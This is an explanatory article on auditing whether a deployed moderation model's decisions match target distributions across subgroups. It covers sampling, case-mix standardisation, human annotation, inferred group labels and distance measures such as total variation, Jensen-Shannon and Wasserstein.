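# Auditing whether a deployed model's decisions match a target distribution across subgroups

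## What the audit compares

Some automated systems must divide their decisions among several options in set proportions. For example, a platform may want its moderation model to remove about half of the posts in a disputed category and leave about a fifth up, because its human moderators split that way on the same posts. An audit compares the target distribution, which is the share of decisions each option should get, with the shares in the system's actual decisions. The auditor counts the actual shares from the decision log, which stores each decision and the data needed to check it. The auditor compares the shares for all cases together, then for each subgroup of cases with a common attribute, such as the language of a post.

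Every decision of this kind is a forced choice, in which the model must pick exactly one option from a fixed list, even for a post that seems half acceptable. *String Seed of Thought* (2025), a paper on prompting language models, uses the term "probabilistic instruction following" for picking from a closed list in set proportions. The main measure for that task is how often each option comes up over many answers, rather than the accuracy of single answers.

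In a hypothetical example, a platform's model chooses whether to leave up, label with a warning or remove each of 20,000 borderline posts a month. Human moderators who decide the same sort of post leave 20 per cent up, label 30 per cent and remove 50 per cent. The platform takes those shares as its target, which means 4,000, 6,000 and 10,000 posts a month. The posts fall into five groups, with 12,000 in group A, 5,000 in B, 2,000 in C, 800 in D and 200 in E.

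The groups matter because a good overall figure can hide bad figures for individual groups. If the model removed all 200 posts in group E and kept to 20/30/50 in every other group, the overall share of removals would rise only from 50 to 50.5 per cent, which would be easy to miss. In *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wu and Bodhwani (2026) describe a starker hypothetical case in which a model reverses the preferences of two equally large groups and still matches the overall shares exactly.

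### From a post to a decision

The model receives the text of a post, usually with some instructions, and computes a score for each option. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities by dividing the exponential of each score by the sum of all the exponentials. Suppose the scores are 0 for leaving the post up, 0.405 for labelling it and 0.916 for removing it. The exponentials are 1, 1.5 and 2.5, and their sum is 5, so the probabilities are 20, 30 and 50 per cent.

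Operators can also divide the scores by a number called the temperature before this step. A low temperature concentrates the probability on the leading option and a high one evens it out. For the same three scores:

| Temperature | Leave up | Label | Remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10.5% | 23.7% | 65.8% |
| 1 | 20.0% | 30.0% | 50.0% |
| 2 | 26.3% | 32.2% | 41.5% |

The order of the options stays the same in every row. Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, points out that, as a result, no temperature will make the model's distribution match people's if the model ranks the options differently from people.

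Language models produce text in small pieces called tokens. An option may take several tokens, and two options may begin with the same one. The probability of a whole option is the probability of its first token times that of each later token given the ones before it. Many operators avoid this calculation by labeling each option with a single letter.

The sampler is the code that turns probabilities and a random number into one decision. It divides the line from 0 to 1 into consecutive segments, one for each option, each as long as that option's probability. In this case, leaving up runs from 0 to 0.2, labelling from 0.2 to 0.5, and removing from 0.5 to 1. The sampler then draws a random number between 0 and 1 and picks the option whose segment contains it, so a draw of 0.37 results in a label.

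The random number normally comes from a pseudorandom generator, a formula whose output looks random but follows entirely from a starting number called the seed. With the seed 42, Python's standard generator always gives 0.639, 0.025 and 0.275 as its first three numbers, on any machine. With the probabilities above, the sampler would remove the first post, leave the second up and label the third. Someone who knows the probabilities, the seed and a post's place in the sequence can therefore work out what the sampler should have done with that post.

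### Why anyone would want this

Always choosing the most popular option instead would mean removing all 20,000 posts in the example, including 10,000 that the target keeps online.

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) calls the aim of matching human shares "distributional pluralism", meaning that a model's answers occur in the same proportions as answers in a reference population. The paper also describes two other ways for a model to reflect the variety of human views. An Overton-pluralistic model sets out the whole range of reasonable answers, and a steerably pluralistic model answers from whichever perspective someone specifies. Only distributional pluralism suits a stream of posts that each need one action, because a system that must remove or keep a post can't set out a range of opinion, and steering requires someone to name a perspective.

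Under Sorensen and colleagues' definition, the model must be as likely as the population to give a particular answer to each prompt. This is stricter than matching only the monthly totals.

Without adjustment, models tend not to match the target distribution. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025) gave several language models from 2024 and 2025 14 choices between two patients who needed the same kidney, repeated each choice 60 times, and compared the answers with those of human participants. People went against the majority in 17.31 per cent of their answers, compared with 0.24 to 6.19 per cent for the models. Dickerson and colleagues argue that a single deployed model that is queried repeatedly should be compared with the whole human distribution, because a model that always returns the dominant answer hides reasonable disagreement and makes its answer look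 more authoritative than it is.

Older arguments for randomizing decisions appeal to fairness. Courts assign cases to judges at random partly because judges differ. *On Fairness, Diversity and Randomness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2017) starts from the idea that each case should have an equal chance of being heard by every possible panel. A single model that always decides the same way removes that chance. *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* (2024) also raises the concern that automated decisions make outcomes uniform, and cites lotteries that have allocated school places and Covid-19 treatments.

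*Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025) cites evidence that users strongly dislike randomised automated decisions. Someone whose post was removed could understandably object if an identical one stayed up. Sorensen and colleagues concede that some systems need tight control and shouldn't leave outcomes to chance, and that a model faithful to a population will repeat harmful opinions as often as people in that population hold them. An audit takes the decision to spread outcomes as given and checks only whether the system does so.

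### Two ways to reach the same shares

If the month's log shows exactly 4,000 posts left up, 6,000 labelled and 10,000 removed, at least two very different systems could have produced those counts.

One system draws one of three outcomes at random for every post, with probabilities of 20, 30 and 50 per cent. Another has a fixed outcome for each post, and these outcomes happen to split 20/30/50 across all posts. An author who posted the same text again could get a different outcome from the first system but would get the same one from the second.

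With one logged decision per post, an auditor can't tell which system is running. Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration*, illustrate the problem with a model that predicts that half the X-ray scans in a set will need a cast. Every scan may be ambiguous, or half may clearly need a cast and the rest clearly not, with the model unable to separate them. One doctor's verdict per scan gives a 50-50 split in both situations. Two independent verdicts per scan distinguish them, because doctors disagree on ambiguous scans but not on clear ones. Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024), in *Experts Don't Cheat*, reach the same conclusion with coins. A prediction of 50 per cent heads fits both a fair coin and a pile of coins with opposite biases that the predictor can't tell apart.

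The same argument applies to the moderation model. Suppose it decides every post a second time with a fresh random number. A system with fixed answers would make the same decision both times on all 20,000 posts. A system that draws its decisions at random would repeat a decision with probability 0.2² + 0.3² + 0.5² = 0.38, so about 7,600 posts would get the same decision both times. A system that mixes the two, such as one that gives fixed answers on spam and draws only on satire, would fall somewhere in between.

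If the fixed answers follow an attribute in the log, such as the length of the post, the auditor may spot the pattern. If the log records the probabilities the system gave each option just before it drew, checking them is enough, since the fixed system would show a 1 and two 0s on every line. Without either kind of evidence, matching totals support only a claim about the totals.

People tend to overlook that the human target has the same ambiguity. A 20/30/50 split in moderators' decisions could mean that they disagree in those proportions on each post, or that they agree on every post and the posts themselves differ. If only one moderator reviewed each post, no one can tell from the decisions which is true.

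### Where a mismatch can enter

Three links connect the target distribution to the logged decision, and any one can fail while the other two work. An auditor with the right data can test each link separately.

A model's probabilities can differ from the target distribution. Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, took 1,618 moral dilemmas from an online forum, each with many human verdicts of "acceptable" or "unacceptable", and asked ten models for as many verdicts as people had given. The models did well where people agreed. Where people split almost evenly, the share of "acceptable" verdicts from the GPT models was off by about 34 percentage points on average, and even the best models often defaulted to one verdict. Russo and colleagues counted answers rather than reading the models' probabilities. Gu, De and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Stochasticity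 in LLMs*, read the probabilities directly in a simpler task. They asked the open model Qwen3-8B for a random digit and found that it gave one digit about 66 per cent of the probability. The version of the model before its final stages of training gave each digit between 5 and 14 per cent, which suggests that the later training removes much of the spread.

A model can also be unsure about the wrong posts. *Two Uncertainties Are Not One* (2026), a study of content moderation, warns that a model can be most confident about posts that people disagree on, such as satire and reclaimed slurs, and less confident about posts they agree on. The model's probabilities might then average 20/30/50 and still be wrong for individual posts.

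A sampler can produce the wrong mix of decisions even when the model's probabilities are correct. If an engineer sets the sampler to always take the most probable option, perfect probabilities of 20/30/50 on each post turn into 20,000 removals. The problem is worse when there is no separate sampler and the operator tells the model to vary its answers. Gu and colleagues told three Gemini models to choose one of four servers to inspect, with equal probability, and repeated the request 1,024 times. With equal inspection, an attacker who picks the least guarded server succeeds 75 per cent of the time. Against the models, the attacker succeeded between 96.6 and 99.9 per cent of the time, so the least guarded server got at most 3.4 per cent of the inspections. In their other tests, models described the distribution correctly in their reasoning but then failed to draw from it. Changing the temperature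 did not fix this.

Strong models can, however, convert a supplied random seed into a draw. *Mutual Debiasing via Dual-Seed Comparison for Probabilistic Sampling in Large Language Models* (2026) has the model write two strings, compare them place by place and compute its own random number from the result. This method came closest to the target in 24 of 25 combinations of model and distribution, but it depends on the model's arithmetic and uses many extra tokens. For a forced choice among three options, ordinary code outside the model works better, and the platform in the example uses it.

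The last link is from the draw to the logged record. A log can lose decisions, store them under the wrong group, or record something other than what the sampler drew. Real moderation logs show how easily the last of these could happen. In *The Gray Area*, Alipour, Phadke and colleagues (2026) studied 4.3 million logged actions from 24 Reddit communities and found that moderators contradicted each other in about one case in seven. (The communities had volunteered their logs and were mostly political or controversial, so the rate elsewhere may well be lower.) In 87 per cent of the disputed sequences a bot acted first and a human last, usually with the human reversing the bot's removal. Alipour and colleagues count the last action as the outcome, which is reasonable for their purpose, but an auditor who did the same would measure the model and its human correctors together. If a model hit 20/30/50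 exactly and people then restored 500 of the 10,000 posts it had removed, a log that kept only the final state would show 22.5/30/47.5.

### A match and a right decision

Even if all three links hold and the shares match in every group, any single decision may still be wrong. Removing a harmless post and leaving up a threat from the same group produces the same shares as doing the reverse. Wu and Bodhwani make the general point that a model can match a population well and still give a particular user an unsuitable answer.

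A model can match the target distribution closely and still get most individual posts wrong. In the earlier case where the moderators agree on every post, 20 per cent of the posts are clearly fine, 30 per cent need a label and 50 per cent clearly break the rules. A model that ignored the posts and chose decisions at random in those proportions would come very close to the target over 20,000 decisions. It would agree with the moderators on about 38 per cent of the posts and contradict them on the other 12,400 or so.

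## Fixing the target for each subgroup

The platform's target of 20/30/50 comes from moderators' decisions on all borderline posts together. Before an auditor can check group C or group E, someone has to decide whether the same shares should apply to that group.

### Three kinds of target

The simplest choice is a single target for every group. This makes sense when the target comes from a rule, such as a lottery that must admit one applicant in ten from every district. It works less well when the target comes from human decisions, because people may have good reasons to treat groups differently. For example, if moderators remove 70 per cent of the posts in a group that attracts a lot of spam, a model that copied them perfectly would miss a 50 per cent target by 20 percentage points.

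The platform could instead take a separate target for each group from human decisions on that group's posts. Wu and Bodhwani calculate the overall target by multiplying each group's target shares by its fraction of all cases and adding up the results. This rule holds only if every case belongs to exactly one group, and it means the platform can't set the overall target independently of the group targets. Group A makes up 60 per cent of the posts, so if its target for removals were 40 per cent and the overall target stayed at 50 per cent, the other four groups would have to average 65 per cent.

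Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Demographic Pluralism*, estimated national opinion from simulated views of demographic groups, and did slightly better overall when they counted every group equally than when they weighted by population. That result concerns their predictions, which had larger errors for the more populous groups, so an auditor has no reason to copy the method. Equal weights would give the 200 posts in group E a fifth of the influence on the overall target, and splitting group E in two would raise that to a third.

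A case-level target starts from individual posts. If ten moderators judge a post and two would leave it up, three would label it and five would remove it, that post's shares are 20/30/50. The target for a group is the average of these shares over the group's posts that are actually in the log:

target share of an option = (h₁ + h₂ + … + hₙ) / n

Here n is the number of the group's posts in the log, h₁ is the share of people who would choose the option for the first post, h₂ is the share for the second, and so on.

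### When the mix of posts changes

Suppose that a group of 2,000 posts a month contains only satire and spam. Moderators leave up 30 per cent of the satire, label 50 per cent and remove 20 per cent. For spam, the shares are 10, 10 and 80 per cent. In these invented figures, the model copies the moderators exactly in both months:

| | Satire | Spam | Left up | Labelled | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
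| First month | 1,000 | 1,000 | 400 (20%) | 600 (30%) | 1,000 (50%) |
| Second month | 1,500 | 500 | 500 (25%) | 800 (40%) | 700 (35%) |

In the second month, the model decides satire and spam exactly as it did before, and only the case mix, the make-up of the posts that reach it, has changed. Its decisions still miss a fixed target of 20/30/50. The total variation distance (TV), which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of shares, is (5 + 10 + 15) / 2 = 15 percentage points, or 0.15. The case-level target, however, changes with the case mix. In the second month its share for leaving posts up is 0.75 × 30 + 0.25 × 10 = 25 per cent, and the same calculation gives 40 per cent for labels and 35 per cent for removals. The model's decisions match these shares, so their distance from the case-level target is zero.

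Statisticians call this adjustment case-mix standardisation. It also catches the opposite error. If the model had left up 400 posts, labelled 600 and removed 1,000 in the second month, it would have matched the 20/30/50 target exactly but removed 300 more posts than the moderators would have.

A separate target for each group doesn't solve the problem if it comes from an earlier period, because it reflects that period's case mix. Standardising by type is also limited, because it assumes people would still split 30/50/20 on satire. If an election brings harsher satire, auditors will need new human judgments to find out that those shares are out of date.

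For the moderation platform, suppose that the case-level targets average 20/30/50 in all five groups in an ordinary month.

### Collecting the human judgments

The platform can estimate each group's target from a random sample of that group's posts. If five moderators judged each of the 20,000 posts, the platform would need 100,000 judgments a month and would have little use for the model.

A given number of judgments is better spread over many posts. In the first month of the satire and spam example, the standard error (the typical size of the sampling error) for removals is 1.6 percentage points with 1,000 posts judged once each, and 2.5 points with 200 posts judged five times each. The platform still needs several judgments on some posts to distinguish disagreement between moderators from differences between posts.

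*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), which proposes a procedure for deciding whether a language model can replace human annotators, recommends at least three people per task, because two give no sign of a consensus. Three is still very few for estimating the share of people choosing each label for one post, since each share can only be 0, 33, 67 or 100 per cent. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) tested samples of 3 to 100 annotators per item to find out how many a model needs to learn from. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) notes that the point at which adding people stops helping can differ between matching a distribution and ranking items by how uncertain they are, so there may be no single right number.

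A model can reduce the human work if people check a random sample of its output. *LLM Analysis of 150+ Years of German Parliamentary Debates on Migration* (Kostikova, Pütz and colleagues, 2025) uses this approach to measure how often speakers expressed solidarity with migrants. Moderation could use roughly the same method. For example, a model predicts that moderators would remove 46 per cent of a group's 2,000 posts. Moderators then judge a random sample of 200 of those posts and remove 51 per cent, compared with the model's prediction of 45 per cent for the same sample. The prediction was 6 points too low on the sample, so the corrected estimate for the whole group is 52 per cent.

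Kostikova and colleagues tested their version of the correction by hiding about four fifths of their human labels and then estimating the shares that the full set of labels gave for each decade. The correction cut the typical error on their most detailed labels from 8.6 to 4.0 percentage points.

### Carrying the target's error forward

Even a random sample differs from the population it is drawn from. Huang, Li and Shao (2025), in *Distribution Shift Alignment Helps LLMs Simulate Survey Response Distributions*, drew small random samples from five large surveys and compared the answers with those of all respondents. They measured the difference with the Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD), which is zero for identical distributions and rises as they differ more. The average JSD between the samples and the full surveys was 0.012. A model that reproduced the full survey perfectly would therefore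 seem slightly wrong to an auditor who had only the sample.

Ignoring the sampling error in a target can produce false alarms. For example, a group's target for removals might be 50 per cent, estimated from 400 human judgments on different posts, while the model removed 54 per cent of the group's 2,000 posts. The standard error is about 2.5 points for the target and 1.1 points for the model's share. An auditor who treated the target as exact would see a difference of 3.6 standard errors and conclude that the model had missed the target. But the combined standard error is the square root of 2.5² + 1.1², or about 2.7 points, so the difference is about 1.5 standard errors, which chance could easily produce.

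For a more complicated target, the auditor can resample the judged posts. A program draws a new set from them at random, allowing repeats, and recomputes the target. It does this perhaps 1,000 times. The auditor then repeats the comparison with each recomputed target and counts how often the conclusion changes.

Judgments by the same moderator are not independent, since some moderators are stricter than others. If ten moderators judge 100 posts each, and the correlation between two decisions by the same moderator is only 0.05, the 1,000 judgments have an effective sample size of about 168, meaning they are as informative as 168 independent judgments. To account for this, the program should resample whole moderators instead of single judgments. Wu and Bodhwani add that the wording of the question, the order of the options and the time of collection also affect human shares. Collecting more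 judgments in the same way won't reduce those errors.

Small groups have the noisiest targets. Huang and colleagues trained a language model to learn how answers shift between groups, such as rural and urban respondents, and used shifts pooled over many groups to improve the estimates for rare ones. This lowered the average JSD from 0.012 to between 0.008 and 0.009. The method assumes that an attribute shifts answers the same way regardless of a person's other attributes. It would also make one model's guesses about people part of the standard for judging another, so an auditor should accept it for group E only if there is a fresh human sample to check it against.

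### How far people are from each other

Split-half comparisons show how much distance to expect between people. The auditor randomly divides the people who judged each post into two halves, measures the distance between the halves' shares, and averages the result over several random splits.

The judgments that set the benchmark should not also score the model. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) uses half of the annotators to estimate the best score any model could reach and the other half to score the models, so that the estimate doesn't fit the noise in one set of labels. It treats a score clearly above the estimate as a warning of a possible problem, such as test labels leaking into training, and never as evidence of superhuman performance.

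In the German study, trained student assistants labelled 2,184 passages that mention migrants. The detailed scheme had ten labels, with four kinds of solidarity, four kinds of anti-solidarity, "mixed" and "none". For each passage with at least three human labels, Kostikova and colleagues compared the human shares with the votes of an ensemble of three open models. They averaged the human comparison over ten random splits, and made a random baseline by shuffling the models' answers across passages. Lower figures mean closer agreement:

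| Comparison | JSD, ten labels | JSD, four broad labels |
|---|---|---|
| Human half against human half | 0.35 | 0.12 |
| Model ensemble against humans | 0.39 | 0.22 |
| Shuffled model answers against humans | 0.69 | 0.47 |

The ensemble is almost as close to people as people are to each other on the detailed labels, but on the four broad labels its distance from people is nearly twice the distance between people. Single models did worse than the ensemble, with a JSD of 0.47 to 0.50 on the detailed labels, but each gave only one label per passage and so could not represent a split between labels.

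The human figures look high partly because each passage had at most five annotators, so the halves were small. Two moderators who each draw a decision from the same 20/30/50 distribution will disagree 62 per cent of the time, so with one person per half the average TV would be 0.62. *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026), which split repeated runs of a model instead of groups of people, likewise notes that figures from half the trials are noisier than figures from all of them. The German study compared the ensemble with all of a passage's annotators at once, which makes it easier for the ensemble to come close to the human figure.

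An auditor also can't use 0.35 as an allowance for a group's totals, because it is an average of distances on single passages. To get a benchmark for group C's monthly shares, the auditor should add up the judgments in each half across the whole group, which cancels out most of the noise, and then compare the halves.

### Defining the groups

An attribute should define a group only if it was fixed before the decision. Posts whose authors appealed would make a poor group, because the model's removals help determine which posts are in it.

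Checking one attribute at a time can miss problems in combinations of attributes. For example, suppose a platform has posts in two languages from new and old accounts, with the same number of posts in each of the four combinations and a target of 50 per cent removals in each. The model removes 60 per cent of posts from new accounts in the first language and old accounts in the second, and 40 per cent in the other two combinations. The removal rate is 50 per cent for each language and each kind of account, but every combination misses the target by 10 percentage points.

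Checking every combination soon leaves too little data in each one. If the platform divided its five groups by two kinds of account and three topics, it would have 30 cells, and group E's 200 posts would be spread over six of them, about 33 in each. Wu and Bodhwani advise reporting cell sizes and comparing coarse with fine estimates before relying on the finer ones.

The auditor should count the cases in each combination of attributes directly. Wu and colleagues had separate population figures for each attribute and multiplied them, which they acknowledge doesn't give the exact size of a combination. If a tenth of 20,000 posts on the platform are in one language and a tenth come from new accounts, multiplying gives 200 posts with both attributes, but the true number could be anything from 0 to 2,000.

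### Missing and inferred group labels

Some cases have no group label, perhaps because a post was too short for the language detector. An auditor who drops them assumes that they resemble the labelled cases, but could instead calculate the range of possible rates. Suppose the model removed 500 of the 1,000 posts known to be in a group, and another 250 posts without a label, 125 of them removed, may belong to it. The group's removal rate is highest if only the 125 removed posts belong to it (625 of 1,125, or 56 per cent) and lowest if only the other 125 do (500 of 1,125, or 44 per cent).

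Sometimes nobody is allowed to collect the label. US credit card and car loan companies, for example, must show that they don't discriminate by race but can't require applicants to state theirs (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018, *Fairness Under Unawareness*). Regulators have therefore estimated race from surnames and addresses, an approach that also matters in the audit of Meta's housing advertisements.

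Wrong group labels make real differences between groups look smaller. Suppose the model removes 70 per cent of the 2,000 posts in group C and 50 per cent of the other 18,000, and a classifier has to infer which posts are in group C. It correctly identifies 1,600 of them, misses 400, and wrongly adds 900 posts from elsewhere. The posts labelled as group C then have a removal rate of (1,600 × 0.7 + 900 × 0.5) / 2,500 = 62.8 per cent. The rate for the rest is (400 × 0.7 + 17,100 × 0.5) / 17,500 = 50.5 per cent. The measured gap is 12.3 points instead of the true 20, even though the classifier labelled 93.5 per cent of the posts correctly.

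Nearly all of the error from inferred group labels is in the small group's figure. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026) show in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* that a figure based on inferred labels is a weighted mixture of the true figures for all the groups, which tends to pull estimated differences towards the majority.

The calculation for group C assumes that the classifier's errors are unrelated to the model's decisions. When they are related, the errors can widen the measured gap instead of narrowing it. In a hypothetical case from Chen and colleagues, a lender approves everyone in a rich neighbourhood and no one in a poor one. The rich neighbourhood has 70 people of race a and 30 of race b, and the poor one has the reverse. The true approval rates are therefore 70 per cent for race a and 30 per cent for race b, a gap of 40 points. An auditor who labelled everyone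 in the rich neighbourhood a and everyone in the poor one b would find a gap of 100 points. In a second hypothetical case, where the lender favours race b within each neighbourhood, the auditor would find a gap of 46 points when the true gap is 10.

Chen and colleagues propose counting each person fractionally, so someone in the rich neighbourhood counts as 0.7 of a person of race a and 0.3 of a person of race b. This gives exactly 40 points in the first case. In the second it gives 18.4, which is much closer than 46 but still wrong, because race affects approval even within the same neighbourhood.

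More data of the same kind wouldn't fix this. *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (2019) shows that inferred labels generally can't determine a disparity unless the auditor makes strong assumptions. In the second case, the neighbourhoods' racial make-up and approval rates are consistent with any true gap from 94 points in favour of race a to 14 points in favour of race b. Reliable labels for a random sample of cases would narrow that range. These could perhaps come from people who volunteer the information, provided they resemble everyone else.

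### Who sets the target

The model's developers should not set the target alone, because they could choose whichever group of people their model already matches. Wu and Bodhwani, writing about images and audio, distinguish the people who appear in a case from the people whose judgments define the target. The same distinction applies in moderation, where Group C's posts may come from a community the moderators don't live in, and its members might split quite differently from the moderators on the same posts. The platform has to choose whose judgments count and explain its choice, because the question can't be settled statistically. The auditor should name the chosen population whenever reporting a match.

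Human decisions may be biased. Suppose moderators remove 60 per cent of the 800 monthly posts in group D but only 50 per cent of comparable posts elsewhere. A model that copied them would remove 80 extra posts a month and match its target, while a model that treated group D like the others would miss it by 10 percentage points. Case-mix standardisation doesn't remove this bias, because the human shares for each post contain it too.

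The platform could collect new judgments with the posts' authors hidden, or use the human shares for comparable posts in other groups. Either way, it needs evidence that the posts are comparable, or it may erase a justified difference. *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* separates measuring a disparity from adjusting for it, because whether to adjust depends on law, ethics and regulation. An auditor can keep the two separate by reporting the model's distance from both the original human shares and the adjusted target. If the platform adopts the adjusted target, it can no longer say that its model decides as its moderators do.

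### Writing down the tolerance

No system will match its target exactly, so the platform also needs a tolerance, the largest true distance from the target that the audit accepts. The platform should write down the tolerance, with a date, before anyone sees the results, because someone who knows that group C came out at 0.06 can easily find reasons to set the tolerance at 0.07.

The auditor also needs to fix other choices at the same time, including the groups, the types of post used for standardisation and the treatment of missing labels. Chen and colleagues found that the estimated gap varied strongly with the confidence required to assign someone to a group, so an auditor who could set that threshold afterwards could in effect choose the result.

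The tolerance should depend on how much harm a mismatch would do. With a total variation distance of 0.05, at least 5 per cent of decisions would have to change to reach the target, or 600 posts a month in group A and 10 in group E. The platform should also compare the tolerance with the error in the target. If it knows the human share only to within 5 points, it can't enforce a tolerance of 2 points until it collects more judgments.

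Group E should have the same tolerance as the other groups, even though 200 posts give so little evidence, because a wrongly removed post matters just as much to an author in group E as to one in group A. If the evidence is too thin to show whether group E is within the tolerance, the auditor should say so rather than widen the tolerance.

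## Choosing a measure of distance

A tolerance of 0.05 can be strict or lenient depending on how the auditor measures distance. Suppose the moderation model misses its target in one of two ways (the figures are invented):

| | Leave up | Label | Remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Shift 1 | 20% | 24% | 56% |
| Shift 2 | 14% | 30% | 56% |

Each shift adds 1,200 removals in a month of 20,000 posts. Shift 1 reduces the number of posts labeled by the same amount, and shift 2 reduces the number left up. Shift 2 is probably worse for the people posting, since it replaces the mildest outcome with the harshest. Whether the audit reflects this difference depends on the distance measure.

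### Total variation distance

The total variation distance (TV), already used in the satire and spam example, has this formula:

TV = ½ × (|p₁ − q₁| + |p₂ − q₂| + … + |p_N − q_N|)

Here N is the number of options, p₁ is the target share of the first option, q₁ is its share in the log, and so on. Shift 1 gives (0 + 6 + 6) / 2 = 6 percentage points, or 0.06. Shift 2 gives (6 + 0 + 6) / 2, which is also 0.06.

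Total variation distance (TV) runs from 0, when the shares are identical, to 1, when the two distributions have no option in common. It is the easiest of the common measures to interpret, because it equals the smallest fraction of decisions that would have to change to match the target. The combined share of any set of options also can't differ from the target by more than the TV. If the TV is 0.06, for example, the share of posts that the model either labels or removes is within 6 percentage points of the target.

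TV can't distinguish the two shifts because it uses only the sizes of the differences, regardless of which options they belong to. Swapping the names "leave up" and "label" in both the target and the log would leave every TV value unchanged. That is fine for options with no natural order, but when one outcome lies between two others, TV ignores that order.

### Kullback-Leibler and Jensen-Shannon divergence

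The Kullback-Leibler divergence (KL) compares shares by their ratios:

KL(p‖q) = p₁ log(p₁/q₁) + p₂ log(p₂/q₂) + … + p_N log(p_N/q_N)

With logarithms to base 2, KL is the average number of extra bits per decision needed to store decisions with shares p using a code designed for shares q. Its minimum is 0, and it has no upper limit. Its value depends on the order of the two distributions. For shift 1, it is 0.0148 bits with the target first and 0.0143 bits with the log first.

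KL becomes infinite if an option has some share in the first distribution and none in the second. This happens easily in a small group. Suppose the platform added a fourth option, referral to a specialist, with a target of 0.5 per cent. A model that followed the target perfectly would still have a 37 per cent chance of never choosing it in group E's 200 posts, and KL with the target first would then be infinite. Putting the log first avoids this, but KL is then infinite if the model uses an option that the target excludes. Analysts sometimes add a small amount to every share to keep KL finite, but the result then depends partly on the amount they add.

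The Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) avoids the problem by comparing each distribution with the midpoint between them:

JSD = ½ × KL(p‖m) + ½ × KL(q‖m), where m = (p + q) / 2

Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) is always finite because every option that either distribution uses has some share at their midpoint. It ranges from 0 to 1 bit, and the order of the two distributions doesn't matter. For shift 1, the midpoint is 20/27/53. The target diverges from it by 0.0036 bits and the log by 0.0037, so the JSD, which is their average, is about 0.0036 bits. The same steps give about 0.0051 bits for shift 2.

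If a fair coin flip determines whether a decision is drawn from the target or from the model, JSD is the average amount of information that the decision alone provides about its source. At 1 bit the decision always identifies the source, and at 0.0036 bits it provides almost no information about it.

JSD is higher for shift 2, but for the wrong reason. A loss of 6 points is a bigger proportional change for an option with a 20 per cent share than for one with 30 per cent. If the model instead moved 6 points from leaving posts up to labelling them, for shares of 14/36/50, it would remove no extra posts, yet JSD would be 0.0058 bits, higher than for either shift.

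Measures based on ratios also give more weight to rare options, and some give them much more weight than JSD does. *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (Giarimpampa, Meier and colleagues, 2026) also used Pearson's chi-square divergence, which divides each squared difference by the reference share. An excess of 3 percentage points counts the same in TV whatever the option's target, but it adds 0.09 to chi-square for an option with a target of 1 per cent and only 0.0018 for one with a target of 50 per cent.

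Giarimpampa and colleagues had six language models simulate the answers to a survey of 20 security practitioners. The models' answers looked close to the human ones on JSD, but chi-square showed large mismatches for most models and ranked them in a very different order than JSD did. The study reports both measures because JSD reflects the overall shape of the distribution and chi-square exposes errors on rare answers. With only 20 respondents, though, each person's answer accounts for 5 percentage points, so the human shares for rare answers are unreliable.

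### Wasserstein distance

The Wasserstein distance (W1) accounts for how far apart the options are. If each option's share is a pile of earth, W1 is the smallest total of amount moved times distance moved that turns one set of piles into the other. It is therefore also called the earth mover's distance, a name that appears in the audit of Meta's housing advertisements.

For ordered options that are one step apart, the calculation needs only running totals:

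W1 = |P₁ − Q₁| + |P₂ − Q₂| + … + |P_{N−1} − Q_{N−1}|

P₁ is the target share of the first option, P₂ is the target share of the first two combined, and Q₁ and Q₂ are the corresponding totals from the log. The target's running totals are 20 and 50 per cent. In shift 1 the log's totals are 20 and 44 per cent, so W1 is 0 + 0.06 = 0.06. In shift 2 they are 14 and 44 per cent, so W1 is 0.06 + 0.06 = 0.12, which is double the shift 1 value because the same amount of probability has moved twice as far.

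| | TV | JSD (bits) | W1 (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift 1 | 0.06 | 0.0036 | 0.06 |
| Shift 2 | 0.06 | 0.0051 | 0.12 |

On this scale, W1 is the average number of steps the logged decisions would have to move to match the target. It ranges from 0 to N − 1, so its maximum is 2 when there are three options. Many researchers divide by N − 1 to get a figure between 0 and 1, which gives 0.03 and 0.06 for the two shifts.

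TV is the special case of W1 in which any two different options count as 1 unit apart. W1 is then the smallest amount of probability that must be moved to turn one set of shares into the other. This amount equals the total surplus of the options whose shares are too large, because all of that surplus must move and it can go straight to the options whose shares are too small. Since both sets of shares add up to 1, the total surplus equals the total shortfall, and each is half the sum of the absolute differences, which is the formula for TV. With these equal distances, both shifts therefore have a W1 of 0.06.

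An auditor who chooses TV therefore assumes that removing a post that should have been labeled is exactly as bad as removing one that should have been left untouched. With only two options, the auditor doesn't need to choose between TV and W1, because the two are always equal when the options are one step apart.

None of these measures gives the direction of an error. A model that removes 6 points too few and labels 6 points too many has the same TV and W1 as shift 1, so the auditor should publish the shares alongside any distance.

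### What researchers have used, and why

*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) compares the answers of nine language models with those of the public and 60 demographic groups, using OpinionQA, a dataset of 1,498 questions from American opinion polls. It measures distance with W1 because poll answers usually have an order, such as from "A great deal" to "Not at all". If everyone in a population answered "A great deal", a model that always answered "A fair amount" would be no closer by TV or KL than one that always answered "Not at all".

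Santurkar and colleagues numbered the answers 1, 2, 3 and so on, and scored each question as 1 − W1/(N − 1), so that 1 is a perfect match. Refusals and hedges didn't fit this order, so they left out refusals and compared those separately, and gave a final hedge option such as "Neither" the average of the other answers' numbers. *Group Preference Optimization* (2023), which uses the same dataset to train models towards the views of particular groups, also rejects KL because KL ignores the order of the answers.

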